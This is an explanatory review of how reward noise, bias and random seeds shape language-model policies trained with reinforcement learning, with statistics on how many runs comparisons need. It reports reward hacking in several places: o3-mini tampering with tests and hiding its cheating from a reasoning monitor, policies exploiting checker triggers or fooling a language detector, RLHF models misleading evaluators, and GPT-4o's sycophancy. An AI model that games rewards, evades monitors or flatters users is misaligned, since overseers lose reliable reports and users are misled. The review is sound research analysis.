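In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence that policies tolerate reward noise. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems without a KL penalty. For a random share of the questions, they reversed the reward for every response, so wrong answers earned 1 and correct ones 0. With 40 percent of questions reversed, the model's score on MATH-500, a standard test, rose from about 5 percent to a peak of 72.02 percent, compared with a peak of 75.85 percent without noise. With 50 percent reversed, training failed, as expected when J = 0.

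The result makes sense because 60 percent of the questions pushed the model towards correct reasoning and only 40 percent pushed it away. But models differ in how many flipped rewards they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30 percent of rewards flipped, although J was still 0.4.

The effect also depends on how the errors are distributed. Lv and colleagues argue that flipping the rewards of individual responses would matter less than flipping the rewards of every response to a question, but another experiment in the review found the opposite. Flipping 10 percent of individual rewards lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping all the rewards in up to 15 percent of groups lowered them by less than 2. GRPO's rescaling may explain this. If all eight responses in a group are correct and the checker marks them all wrong, their rewards stay equal and the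 policy learns nothing from them. If it marks only one wrong, rescaling gives that response an advantage of −2.6 and the others +0.4, so the policy learns to avoid a correct answer.

Lv and colleagues also trained policies on learned reward models for open-ended questions. The policy trained on a reward model with 85 percent accuracy beat the one trained on a reward model with 75 percent accuracy by a net 4 percent of comparisons, which could easily be sampling error with 200 test prompts. A reward model with 65 percent accuracy produced a clearly worse policy.

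These experiments measured how well the policies performed, not how similar they were, so accuracy could be robust to noise even if other behaviour was not. Rad and colleagues' equations predict that one way of answering correctly will displace the others, as happened in Lochab and colleagues' toy policy.

### Why noise averages out and bias does not

Suppose a reward has a random error of +0.5 or −0.5 on every response, plus a bonus of 0.01 for flattery, and half of the responses flatter. After n responses, the average random error on the flattering responses typically differs from the average on the others by about 1/√n, which is 0.1 after 100 responses, 0.01 after 10,000 and 0.001 after a million. The bonus stays at 0.01, so the random errors hide it early in training, but after enough responses it has the larger influence, even though each random error is 50 times its size.

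The errors of a retrained reward model fall between these two cases. The calculation assumes a fresh random error for every response, but a reward model gives the same response the same score each time, so more sampling won't correct the score of a response it overrates. Its errors can still cancel across prompts, but not if many of them favour the same habit, as with the T5 reward models that made policies write more lists. A policy that tolerates randomly flipped rewards may therefore not tolerate a new reward model.

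### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and consistent errors. They trained small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, where they could check every answer exactly, and inserted one kind of error at a time into the checker. Random errors at rates of 20 or 50 percent mostly delayed learning.

Consistent false positives did much more damage. In one run, the checker accepted any response that contained the word "Certainly". The policy learned to open its answers that way, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a perfect checker. Once every response earned the full reward, the reward no longer favored correct arithmetic. In another run, the checker accepted any response that contained "python". The policy learned to write imitation Python code followed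 by an invented output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6 percent.

The two words have different effects because they tend to appear in different kinds of responses. A response that starts with "Certainly" usually goes on to work through the problem as normal, while one that mentions Python tends to skip the arithmetic. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage, the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would receive from a perfect checker. They repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers and found the following pattern.

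| Trigger at the start of training | Responses with it are better than average | Responses with it are worse than average |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Accuracy levels off | Accuracy collapses |
| Rare | Trigger spreads, accuracy levels off | Trigger usually dies out |

The same flaw in a reward can therefore be harmless for one starting model and disastrous for another that uses the trigger phrase more often.

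The number of errors a checker made was a poor predictor of how much it harmed the policy. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted any answer within a certain distance of the right one with a stricter checker that accepted near misses on only one side. The stricter checker made fewer errors at the start of training but led to a worse policy, apparently because it taught the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate. This supports Xu's claim that the direction of a perturbation matters more than its size.

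However, the experiment does not show that tiny perturbations are enough. A wrong answer containing "python" earned 1 instead of 0, the largest change possible on this scale. The perturbation was small only on average, because few responses contained the word at first. The experiment is therefore a reason to be cautious about average error rates, but it does not demonstrate Xu's theorem, which concerns changes that are small for every response.

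Consistent false negatives were less harmful, because the policy could learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo, another open model, inserted repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Both models went on to learn arithmetic, but a chart of accuracy would not show how their behaviour had changed.

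Similar failures occur with reward errors that nobody introduced on purpose. Gupta and Joshi describe a language model judge that tended to approve answers beginning with a stock opening to an argument, whatever followed. A policy trained on its judgments came to include the phrase "Thought Process:" in 94 percent of its outputs. With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty responses. All ten runs used the same reward, so a flaw in it mattered only if the policy happened to produce responses that exploited it.

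Not every consistent error has this effect. In one programming experiment in the review, incomplete tests let some wrong programs pass. These passes inflated the training reward but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged, and the policy did not learn to produce more of these programs over 800 steps.

Using a perfect checker on some training steps can limit the damage from a flawed one. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using one every ten steps largely restored learning when accuracy would otherwise have levelled off. Preventing the "python" collapse required one every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept the trigger phrase, because correct work that included it passed both checkers.

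### Can a completely random reward change a policy?

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that a policy can learn from a reward assigned by coin toss, although by the averaging argument it should learn nothing. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, which started at 49.4 percent.

| Reward given for | Gain in percentage points |
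|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| A particular incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| An answer in the requested box format | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from the incorrect and random rewards, and some got worse. According to Shao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math differed because it often reasoned in Python code without running it. Before training, 65 percent of its responses did this, and 60.9 percent of those were correct, compared with 28.0 percent of the rest. Training with incorrect or random rewards raised the share of responses that used code to about 90 percent or more.

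Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20 percent, a token with a probability of 1 percent can rise only to 1.2 percent, while one at 90 percent can rise to 100 percent. The limit therefore restricts rare tokens more than common ones, which can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. If this is right, the random rewards average out, but the training algorithm adds a consistent bias.

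Other researchers dispute the explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduces the gains but attributes them to test questions that leaked into Qwen's pretraining data. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. On a fresh test, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on spurious rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), however, reports gains in models outside the Qwen family and argues that the bias from clipping is too small to explain them.

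In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated new arithmetic problems to avoid leaked questions. They took two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from slightly later, after training had begun on more selective data. They collected responses from each version, assigned random rewards, and trained both versions on the same responses and rewards. They repeated each combination 16 times.

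| Source of responses | Version trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain (points) | Accuracy of best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

Identical responses and rewards had very different effects on the two versions, so the outcome depended on the model being trained. Results also varied widely between runs. In the second row, the best run gained 66.5 points, so the other 15 gained less than half a point on average. Random rewards average out over many runs, but a single run gets only one set of them, and training can amplify an early change that happens to help. An experimenter who saw only the best run would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the reward.

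The prompt also affected accuracy. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5 to 68.5 percent. When they randomized the instruction too, accuracy never rose above 23 percent. In these experiments the reward contained no information about which answers were correct, so the improvement must have drawn on abilities the model already had.

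### Incomplete rewards are not small perturbations

Xu also reinterprets several published failures as evidence for the theory, but in most of them the reward left out something important, which is a different problem from a slight change to a reward.

OpenAI trained versions of its o3-mini model on programming tasks and rewarded them for passing tests. The models learned to tamper with the tests, and attempts to cheat rose to nearly 80 percent. On a problem the model cannot solve, tampering earns the full reward and an honest attempt earns nothing, so the two rewards are far from equal. OpenAI then added a penalty whenever a monitor detected cheating in the model's written reasoning. The model cheated less, but when it did cheat, the cheating no longer showed in its reasoning. Xu presents this as an abrupt switch between strategies but acknowledges that the size of the reward change is unknown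 and may have been significant.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, human evaluators rated a model's answers 9.4 points more accurate after RLHF, although the answers' true accuracy fell by 1.8 points. Xu describes this as a jump from a faithful style to a persuasive one. But the study compares a model before and after training on one reward. Testing sensitivity to the reward would require training separate policies on two slightly different rewards.

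The study's setup also makes its result hard to generalise. In the main task, the model read a story, chose between answers A and B to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The training code cut each story to 482 tokens, so in most cases the model lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model received the question, the answers and the argument, but none of the story. It could reward an argument for sounding convincing but could not check it.

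Other researchers later repeated one version of this task with the full stories, a newer model, and a prompt to reason before answering. True accuracy then rose along with the reward. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower but still did not fall during training. The missing text therefore had a large effect on accuracy, though it may not explain the whole original result. The researchers did not repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the model on the programming task. Wen and colleagues defend the original design by arguing that limited text is common in practice and that human evaluators often lack the time to read a long source.

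The original setup does resemble a tie in one respect. When the researchers reran the unmodified code, each trained policy gave the same letter, A or B, on about 98 percent of questions. The starting model already chose B 88.5 percent of the time. Without the story, neither letter had a reliable advantage in reward, but the policy still settled on one, much as GX-Chen and colleagues' model did when 1 and 2 earned the same reward.

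## How much does the outcome vary when only the random seed changes?

Two policies trained with the same reward, prompts and settings can still turn out differently. Across repeated training runs, benchmark scores have a standard deviation of less than one point in some projects and about five points in others. Behaviours that the reward does not determine can vary more, but researchers measure them less often. To tell whether a new reward model caused the difference between one run under it and one run under the old model, developers therefore need to know how much runs under the same reward model differ.

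### How chance becomes a habit

Runs usually start from the same reference model, so the seed affects the outcome mainly by changing the prompt order and which responses the policy samples. The first responses determine the first updates, and those updates change what the policy samples next.

Pólya's urn shows how such a process can magnify chance. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. We draw a ball at random, put it back with another of the same colour, and repeat. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red again rises from one half to two thirds. After many draws, the share of red balls settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 percent, though the average over many urns stays at 50 percent. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, the early draws matter less, and the final share has a standard deviation of only 11 percentage points.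 In training, small updates that each average over many responses have a similar steadying effect.

Unlike the urn, training can favour one behaviour over another. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, studied models that can use tools, such as running code, and derived how the reward changes the share of responses that do so. Call this share I. Let C be the success rate of responses that use a tool and D the success rate of those that don't. In an idealised version of training,

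rate of change of I = I(1 − I)(C − D).

Tool use spreads if it helps and declines if it hurts. If C equals D, the reward gives no push in either direction.

The equation uses exact averages, but a training run estimates them from samples. Suppose a batch contains 50 responses that use a tool and 50 that don't, and both kinds succeed half the time on average. Their success rates within the batch will typically differ by about 10 percentage points, so chance pushes some runs towards tools early on and others away from them. The factor I(1 − I) is small when nearly all or nearly no responses use a tool, so a run that drifts to either extreme tends to stay there for a long time.

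GRPO reinforces rare successes especially strongly, because its rescaling gives a lone correct response in a group of eight an advantage of about +2.6. But the policy learns nothing from a group with no correct response. When the policy solves a problem 5 percent of the time, only about one group in three contains a correct response, so whether a run learns from the problem on a given attempt depends heavily on chance.

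Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested how repeatable a model's correct answers are in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*. They took correct answers to 20 moderately difficult mathematics problems from Qwen3-4B-Base, cut each answer off just before a 32-token passage, and had the model finish it 64 times. The new endings were correct 58 percent of the time when the model had been confident about the original passage, but only 39 percent of the time when it had been uncertain. Some correct answers therefore depended on a choice the model would often not make again. A training run that samples such a choice early can reinforce it, while another run may not sample it until later.

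Penalties can also strengthen an early lead. When training makes one token less likely, the others must become more likely. A single update raises each alternative's logit (the number the model converts into a probability) in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely alternatives gain the most. Yeo and colleagues prove that such an update never spreads probability more evenly over the remaining tokens.

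Large batches reduce the effect of chance more for common behaviors than for rare ones. Suppose each training step samples 1,000 responses. A habit that appears in 10 percent of responses will appear about 100 times in the first step of every run, so all runs get similar evidence about it. A trick that appears once in 10,000 responses will appear in the first step of only about one run in ten, and about one run in 20 will not have sampled it even after 30 steps. Runs can therefore first sample a response that exploits the same reward flaw at very different times. This may be why only five of the ten runs that Gupta and Joshi describe collapsed under the same flawed judge.

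### How much do scores vary?

The smallest spread comes from *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026), a study of competitive programming that used reinforcement learning to train models with 32 billion and 7 billion parameters. The reward was 1 if a program passed a set of tests and 0 if it didn't. The study used six versions of the reward, which differed in the maximum size of the test inputs, and repeated three of them with three seeds each.

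In *SD-Search*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They repeated two reinforcement learning methods and one supervised method with five seeds each. The table compares these results with those from *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, which used supervised training to teach a model to reason in Greek.

| Training | Runs per setting | Score | Standard deviation (points) |
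|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, 32 billion parameters | 3 | Problems solved at the first attempt | 0.5 or less |
| Programming, 7 billion parameters | 3 | Problems solved at the first attempt | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| Search, 3 billion parameters | 5 | Average accuracy on seven benchmarks | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Reasoning in Greek, 35 billion parameters | 3 | Average accuracy on three kinds of task | 4.4 |

Verma reports a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds, a much larger spread than in the other reinforcement learning studies. Verma trained on one or a few GPUs, whereas Zheng and colleagues used 256 for each run of their larger model. The projects also differ in their tasks, algorithms and tests, so we can't attribute the difference in spread to any one cause. Zheng and colleagues suggest that smaller models are more sensitive to their starting conditions, but their two models also had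 different training histories.

Averaging over several benchmarks can hide larger variation on individual ones. In Ma and colleagues' results, the standard deviation ranged from 0.6 points on a benchmark with more than 11,000 questions to 2.8 points on one with 125. If the seven benchmarks had varied independently, their average would have had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points instead of the observed 0.7 to 0.8. This suggests that some runs were slightly better across all the benchmarks.

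A standard deviation estimated from three or five runs is very uncertain. For the Greek model, the 95 percent confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. The programming result is more certain, because the 32-billion-parameter model varied little under all three versions of the reward that the team repeated. Combining those nine runs gives an upper limit of about 1.1 points on the standard deviation.

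A standard deviation can also be misleading when results fall into separate groups. The three Greek models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, which looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary scatter. In one of Mao and colleagues' experiments with random rewards, a single run accounted for nearly all the improvement. In such cases, the share of runs in each group is more informative, but estimating it takes many runs. If five runs out of ten collapse, the true collapse rate could be anywhere from 19 to 81 percent.

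### Stable scores, different behaviour

Changing the seed can have little effect on a model's score but still change how the model succeeds or fails. In the programming study, one reward used every test, and another used only tests with inputs shorter than 1,000 characters. Slow programs can pass tests with short inputs, so the second reward gave less incentive to write efficient code. The table shows the average results for the 32-billion-parameter model, with the standard deviation across three seeds.

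| Tests used in the reward | All problems: solved | Hard problems: too slow or too much memory | Hard problems: wrong answer or crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests | 61.6% ± 0.2 | 8.7% ± 0.9 | 49.0% ± 3.3 |
| Short inputs only | 61.7% ± 0.5 | 17.3% ± 1.3 | 37.5% ± 0.7 |

With the full set of tests, the rate of wrong answers and crashes on the 123 hard problems had a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points, or about four problems. The overall success rate varied much less, partly because it covers more problems.

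Changing the tests that determine the reward shifted the rates of the two kinds of failure by 8.6 and 11.5 points, much more than they varied between seeds. The share of problems solved hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at that number would have concluded that the new reward made no difference. However, the change to the reward was substantial, because a correct but slow program could go from earning 0 to earning 1.

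Hu and colleagues found an even larger difference in behaviour between models with similar scores. They trained three starting models on supervised examples that contained one tool call, two or three, or at least four, then trained all three with the same reinforcement learning recipe. The final models answered 67.7, 67.7 and 66.2 percent of questions correctly, but used tools on 75, 21 and 5 percent of the questions. Because the starting models differed, these figures do not measure the effect of the seed.

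In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, some behaviours varied much more across seeds than others. All three seeds produced models that reasoned almost entirely in Greek, with a typical length between 132 and 152 words. But the models left out the requested answer line in 10, 41 and 3 percent of responses. The model that left it out most often also had the lowest score.

Another pair of runs in the same study differed on logic questions, where the model had to judge whether a statement was true, false or unknown. The model correctly labelled 84.7 percent of the true statements with one seed but only 17.3 percent with the other, because it answered "unknown" to many of them. Its performance on false and unknown statements was the same in both runs.

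Models with the same accuracy can disagree about individual questions. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older model that classifies text, with five seeds. On a benchmark of yes/no questions, the average accuracy was 85 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.24 points. Yet two models trained with different seeds gave opposite answers to about 5 percent of the questions. Each was right on roughly half of these, so their overall accuracy was nearly the same.

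#### Harmful responses

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how the seed affects safety. They fine-tuned two small models on ordinary instructions and answers that included no safety-related questions, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They gave each model 440 unsafe requests and counted how many it fulfilled.

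For Llama-3.2-1B after four passes through one dataset, this harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across five seeds, the widest range in the study. Sampling the responses probably caused some of this variation, but sampling error alone would typically spread five such scores over less than 0.05.

Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful with every seed, but other conclusions depended on the seed. For example, the Llama models were on average more harmful when they sampled their words more randomly, but a researcher who had trained only one model might have found the opposite.

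Fraser and colleagues used supervised training, in which every run learns from the same written answers. Reinforcement learning might produce more variation because each policy learns from its own responses, or less if a strong KL penalty keeps the runs close together. None of the repeated-run studies above trained several policies on one RLHF reward model and compared how often they refused requests, flattered users or expressed particular values. Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies on a single reward but compared only their scores. Eisenstein and colleagues compared list use, with only one policy run per reward model.

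### How many runs does a comparison need?

Suppose we want to know whether one training method scores higher than another. We train n policies with each method, and the results of each method have a standard deviation of σ. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of √(2σ²/n). By the usual 5 percent standard, a difference is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80 percent chance of passing that threshold, the true gap Δ must be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

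n ≈ 2 × 2.8² × σ²/Δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ²/Δ².

Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of runs, and so does doubling the standard deviation.

| True gap between methods | Runs per method if σ = 5 points | Runs per method if σ = 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 | 1 |
| 3 points | 44 | 2 |
| 2 points | 99 | 4 |
| 1 point | 393 | 16 |

The smallest numbers are too low because the formula assumes that we know σ. A team that runs each method once or twice has almost no information about σ. Across the confidence interval for the Greek model, detecting a 5-point gap could take anywhere from 4 to about 480 runs per method.

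The standard deviation in the formula is the spread between independent training runs. Verma warns against using the fluctuation of scores during a single run instead, or the error from testing a model on a limited number of questions.

Repeated runs can take a great deal of compute. One run of the 32-billion-parameter programming model used 256 GPUs for about 44 hours, or roughly 11,300 GPU-hours. The observed standard deviation was at most about half a point, so a handful of runs would be enough to detect a 2-point gap. If the standard deviation were 5 points, detecting the same gap would take 198 runs, or 2.2 million GPU-hours.

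Reducing the variation can take less compute than adding runs. In one of Verma's comparisons, a version of the model compressed to 4-bit numbers varied about a third as much between seeds as the uncompressed version. The formula squares σ, so the required number of runs fell from 56 to about 7.

The number of seeds needed to detect a difference also depends on the measure. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained two kinds of small game-playing agent with 30 seeds each and tested every agent several times. About ten seeds per kind were enough to detect a 10-point gap in the final success rate, but detecting a gap of the same size in a yes/no verdict on whether the agent had learned the task took about 100 seeds. The verdict depended on whether two consecutive test scores passed a threshold, so a small error in one score could reverse it. Evaluation noise accounted for 76 percent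 of the variation in the verdict.

Reporting only the best run makes a method look better than it is. If σ is 5 points, the best of five runs will score about 5.8 points above the average run. A team that compares its best run with a single run of an older method would therefore report a gain of almost 6 points on average, even if the two methods were equally good.

### Separating the reward model from the policy run

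The same reasoning can show how much of the variation comes from retraining the reward model. Suppose a team trains five reward models with different seeds, trains five policies on each of them, and samples 1,000 responses from each of the 25 policies to measure how often they flatter the user. The total variation then has three parts:

- σ_R², the variance between reward models
- σ_P², the variance between policy runs on one reward model
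- σ_E², the sampling error in one policy's measured rate

Suppose the average flattery rate is 20 percent, and the measured rates of policies trained on the same reward model have a variance of 5.6 squared percentage points. Measuring each rate from 1,000 responses adds a sampling variance, σ_E², of 1.6. Subtracting this leaves σ_P² = 5.6 − 1.6 = 4.0, which is a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between policy runs.

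The team then averages the results of the five policies for each reward model, and these averages have a variance of 10.1. The policies and the sampling contribute 5.6/5, or about 1.1, of that, because each average covers five policies. Subtracting this leaves σ_R² = 9.0, a standard deviation of 3 points between reward models. In this example, retraining the reward model changes flattery more than repeating the policy run does.

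If the team trains R reward models and P policies on each, the standard error of the overall average is

√( σ_R²/R + (σ_P² + σ_E²)/(R × P) ).

The table applies this formula to three ways of training 25 policies.

| Reward models | Policies per reward model | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.4 |
| 25 | 1 | 0.8 |

Training 25 policies on one reward model gives a poor estimate of the whole recipe's average result, because they all share that reward model's peculiarities. Training one policy on each of 25 reward models gives the best estimate of that average, but it cannot separate the effect of the reward model from the effect of the policy run. Training five policies on each of five reward models can estimate the average and separate the two effects, although its estimate of σ_R² would be rough with only five reward models.

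The right design also depends on what the team wants to claim. If it wants to know whether a particular new reward model produces more flattery than the old one, it only has to average over policy runs. With the variances above, detecting a 3-point difference would take about 10 policies per reward model. If it wants to attribute the difference to the new preference data, it must also account for random variation in reward model training. It would then need about 26 reward models for each dataset, with one policy trained on each reward model.

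Using the same policy seeds for every reward model can make a comparison more precise. If one order of prompts helps all policies, the benefit cancels out when we compare two policies trained with that order. If results with the same seed have a correlation of ρ, comparing them in pairs reduces the number of runs needed by a fraction ρ. Reveron-Fonseca compared agents this way. The saving may be small for large language models, because most of the variation can come from sources the seed does not control, as it did for Sahu and Pandey's computer-using agent.

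Evaluating every policy on the same prompts removes another source of noise, because a difficult set of prompts then affects all the results alike. But to draw conclusions about other prompts, the team would also need to estimate how much the difference between policies varies from prompt to prompt.

### Repeating a run and reproducing a result

People use "reproducible" to mean either that the same code, data and seed produce the same model, or that new runs of the same recipe give a similar range of results.

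Small training runs can be repeated exactly. Reveron-Fonseca trained the game-playing agents on one laptop, and rerunning a seed gave the same weights. Exact repetition is harder for large language models, which train on many processors at once. Zheng and colleagues, for example, used some GPUs to generate responses while others updated the model. In a system like this, a slight delay can change which version of the model generates a response. Tiny rounding differences can also change a token, and every later token in the response depends on it.

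Repeating a run exactly, with the same seed, helps find bugs and confirm that the published code produced the published model. But it provides no evidence that the result was typical, because every random choice is the same. Testing the recipe requires new seeds, and the new results don't have to match the old ones exactly. If five runs average 70 points with a standard deviation of 5, a sixth run could score between about 55 and 85 and still be consistent with them.

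Readers can judge a result much better if researchers report the number of runs, what differed between them, and the score of every run, including failures. Reveron-Fonseca's plan also guarded against selective reporting by fixing the seeds before training began, requiring interrupted runs to restart with the same seed, and keeping a final set of game maps sealed until the analysis was fixed. Researchers who train language models could seal a set of test prompts in the same way.

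Reports also need to include the evaluation settings, because these can affect the results more than the seed does. Verma evaluated one search agent twice, with 500 questions per dataset each time, and got averages of 30.8 and 23.1 percent. Verma has not resolved the discrepancy. In another case, a trained model scored 16.7 points higher than its starting model when it answered directly, but 23.6 points lower when it reasoned first.

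Researchers who can't do dozens of runs can still learn a lot from a few. The team that taught models to reason in Greek spent weeks building new datasets to raise accuracy before it retrained one configuration with a new seed. The score changed by up to 7.7 points, more than any improvement the team had attributed to a dataset or training recipe, and it withdrew five conclusions it had written down. It kept only one accuracy result, a 6.9-point difference between training recipes that it had estimated from 15 separately trained models.

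## Have small reward changes altered deployed models?

Changes to the reward have altered deployed models, sometimes in ways that developers noticed only after release. OpenAI has described two cases in detail: an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, and a tendency of several GPT-5 models to mention goblins too often. OpenAI did not publish the size of either reward change, so neither case proves that a tiny change can have a large effect. The evidence about the cause is stronger in the goblin case, where the mentions seem to have increased gradually.

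### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message). It began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

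GPT-4o's training combined several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this signal and the update's other changes, which involved memory and fresher data, together weakened the primary reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. They could have done harm together if competing responses had nearly equal rewards. Suppose a plain answer has a reward 0.05 higher than a flattering one, and two changes each add 0.03 to the flattering answer's reward. Either change alone leaves the plain answer ahead, but both together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.01. We don't know whether this happened in GPT-4o, because OpenAI has not published the rewards of competing responses.

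Comparing average rewards would not always reveal the danger either. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how the optimal policy under a KL penalty changes the rate of agreement with a user's false claim. If the reference model agrees with probability p, then

change in rate = p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀)/Z,

where M₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over responses that agree, M₀ is the same average over responses that don't, and Z is the average over all responses. With a strong penalty, the rate rises if agreeing responses have the higher average reward. With a weak one, a few agreeing responses with very high scores can outweigh all the others.

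For example, suppose the reference model agrees with the user 20 percent of the time. Responses that correct the user all score 1.0. Of those that agree, 99 percent score 0.9 and 1 percent score 2.0, for an average of 0.91. The optimal policy agrees 19 percent of the time at β = 1, but 98 percent at β = 0.1.

#### Why the tests missed it

The model generally did well on OpenAI's automated evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, because the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test (a comparison of two versions on live users) seemed to like it. The metrics for such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to the reward. A model trained to earn these ratings should do well on them even if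 its answers have become worse in other ways.

The update combined a new reward signal with changes to data and memory, so it was not necessarily a small change, although OpenAI had expected "a fairly subtle update". It changed the model's behaviour enough that OpenAI withdrew the model within days, but OpenAI published no rates of sycophancy from before and after the update.

OpenAI inferred the cause but did not demonstrate it. It calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says that each change "may have played a part". Restoring the old model removed all the changes at once, so OpenAI could not tell from the rollback which of them mattered. To test the ratings signal, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model without it, preferably with several seeds. Shapira and colleagues similarly criticize the wider literature because most of its evidence that RLHF increases sycophancy is observational.

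### Where the goblins came from

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that "goblin" had become 175 percent more common in ChatGPT's responses and "gremlin" 52 percent more common. The increases did not seem alarming at the time, but a larger one with GPT-5.4 led to a second investigation, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

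"Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT, produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. The personality's system prompt asked for playful language, which explains part of the difference.

The rest seems to come from the reward. OpenAI compared responses to the same task that did and did not mention goblins or gremlins. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher average scores to the responses with these words. This figure measures how consistent the bias was but not how large, so a bonus of 0.001 could produce it as well as a bonus of 0.5. The bias may not have been tiny, because OpenAI writes that it had unknowingly given "particularly high rewards" to creature metaphors.

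Comparing responses to the same task rules out the explanation that some topics lead to both goblins and high scores. But responses with goblins may also have been more playful in general, which the reward was supposed to encourage. Replacing only the word "goblin" in a response and scoring it again would show whether the word itself raised the score.

The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but the habit also appeared outside it. OpenAI tracked mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. In the deployed models, the change was less even across personalities. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* uses OpenAI's data to give the change in mentions from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 for each personality.

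| Personality | Change in mentions of "goblin" |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient, Professional | Decrease |

Mentions rose about 40-fold under the Nerdy personality but only 64 percent under the default personality, which has no special style, so the habit did not spread in equal proportion. These are relative increases, so mentions could still be rare even after rising 40-fold.

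### How reused outputs keep a habit alive

Developers often use a model's responses to train the next model, and OpenAI describes how this can create a feedback loop. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded responses contain a tic such as "goblin". Reinforcement learning makes the tic more common. Some of the responses that contain it then become examples for supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate them word for word. That model produces the tic more readily, and the loop can start again.

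Such a loop could amplify a small bonus b. One round of training with a KL penalty of weight β multiplies the odds of the tic by exp(b/β). If the resulting policy becomes the reference model for the next round, that round multiplies the odds by the same factor again, so k rounds have the same effect as one round with a bonus of kb. With b = 0.05 and β = 0.1, one round raises the tic from 0.1 to about 0.16 percent of responses, and five rounds raise it to 1.2 percent. Developers mix reused responses with other data, which would weaken the effect, but selecting the highest-scoring responses for reuse would strengthen it.

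This also explains how a habit can persist after the reward for it ends. Once the tic is part of the reference model, removing the bonus only stops the tic from growing further, and the KL penalty works against removing it.

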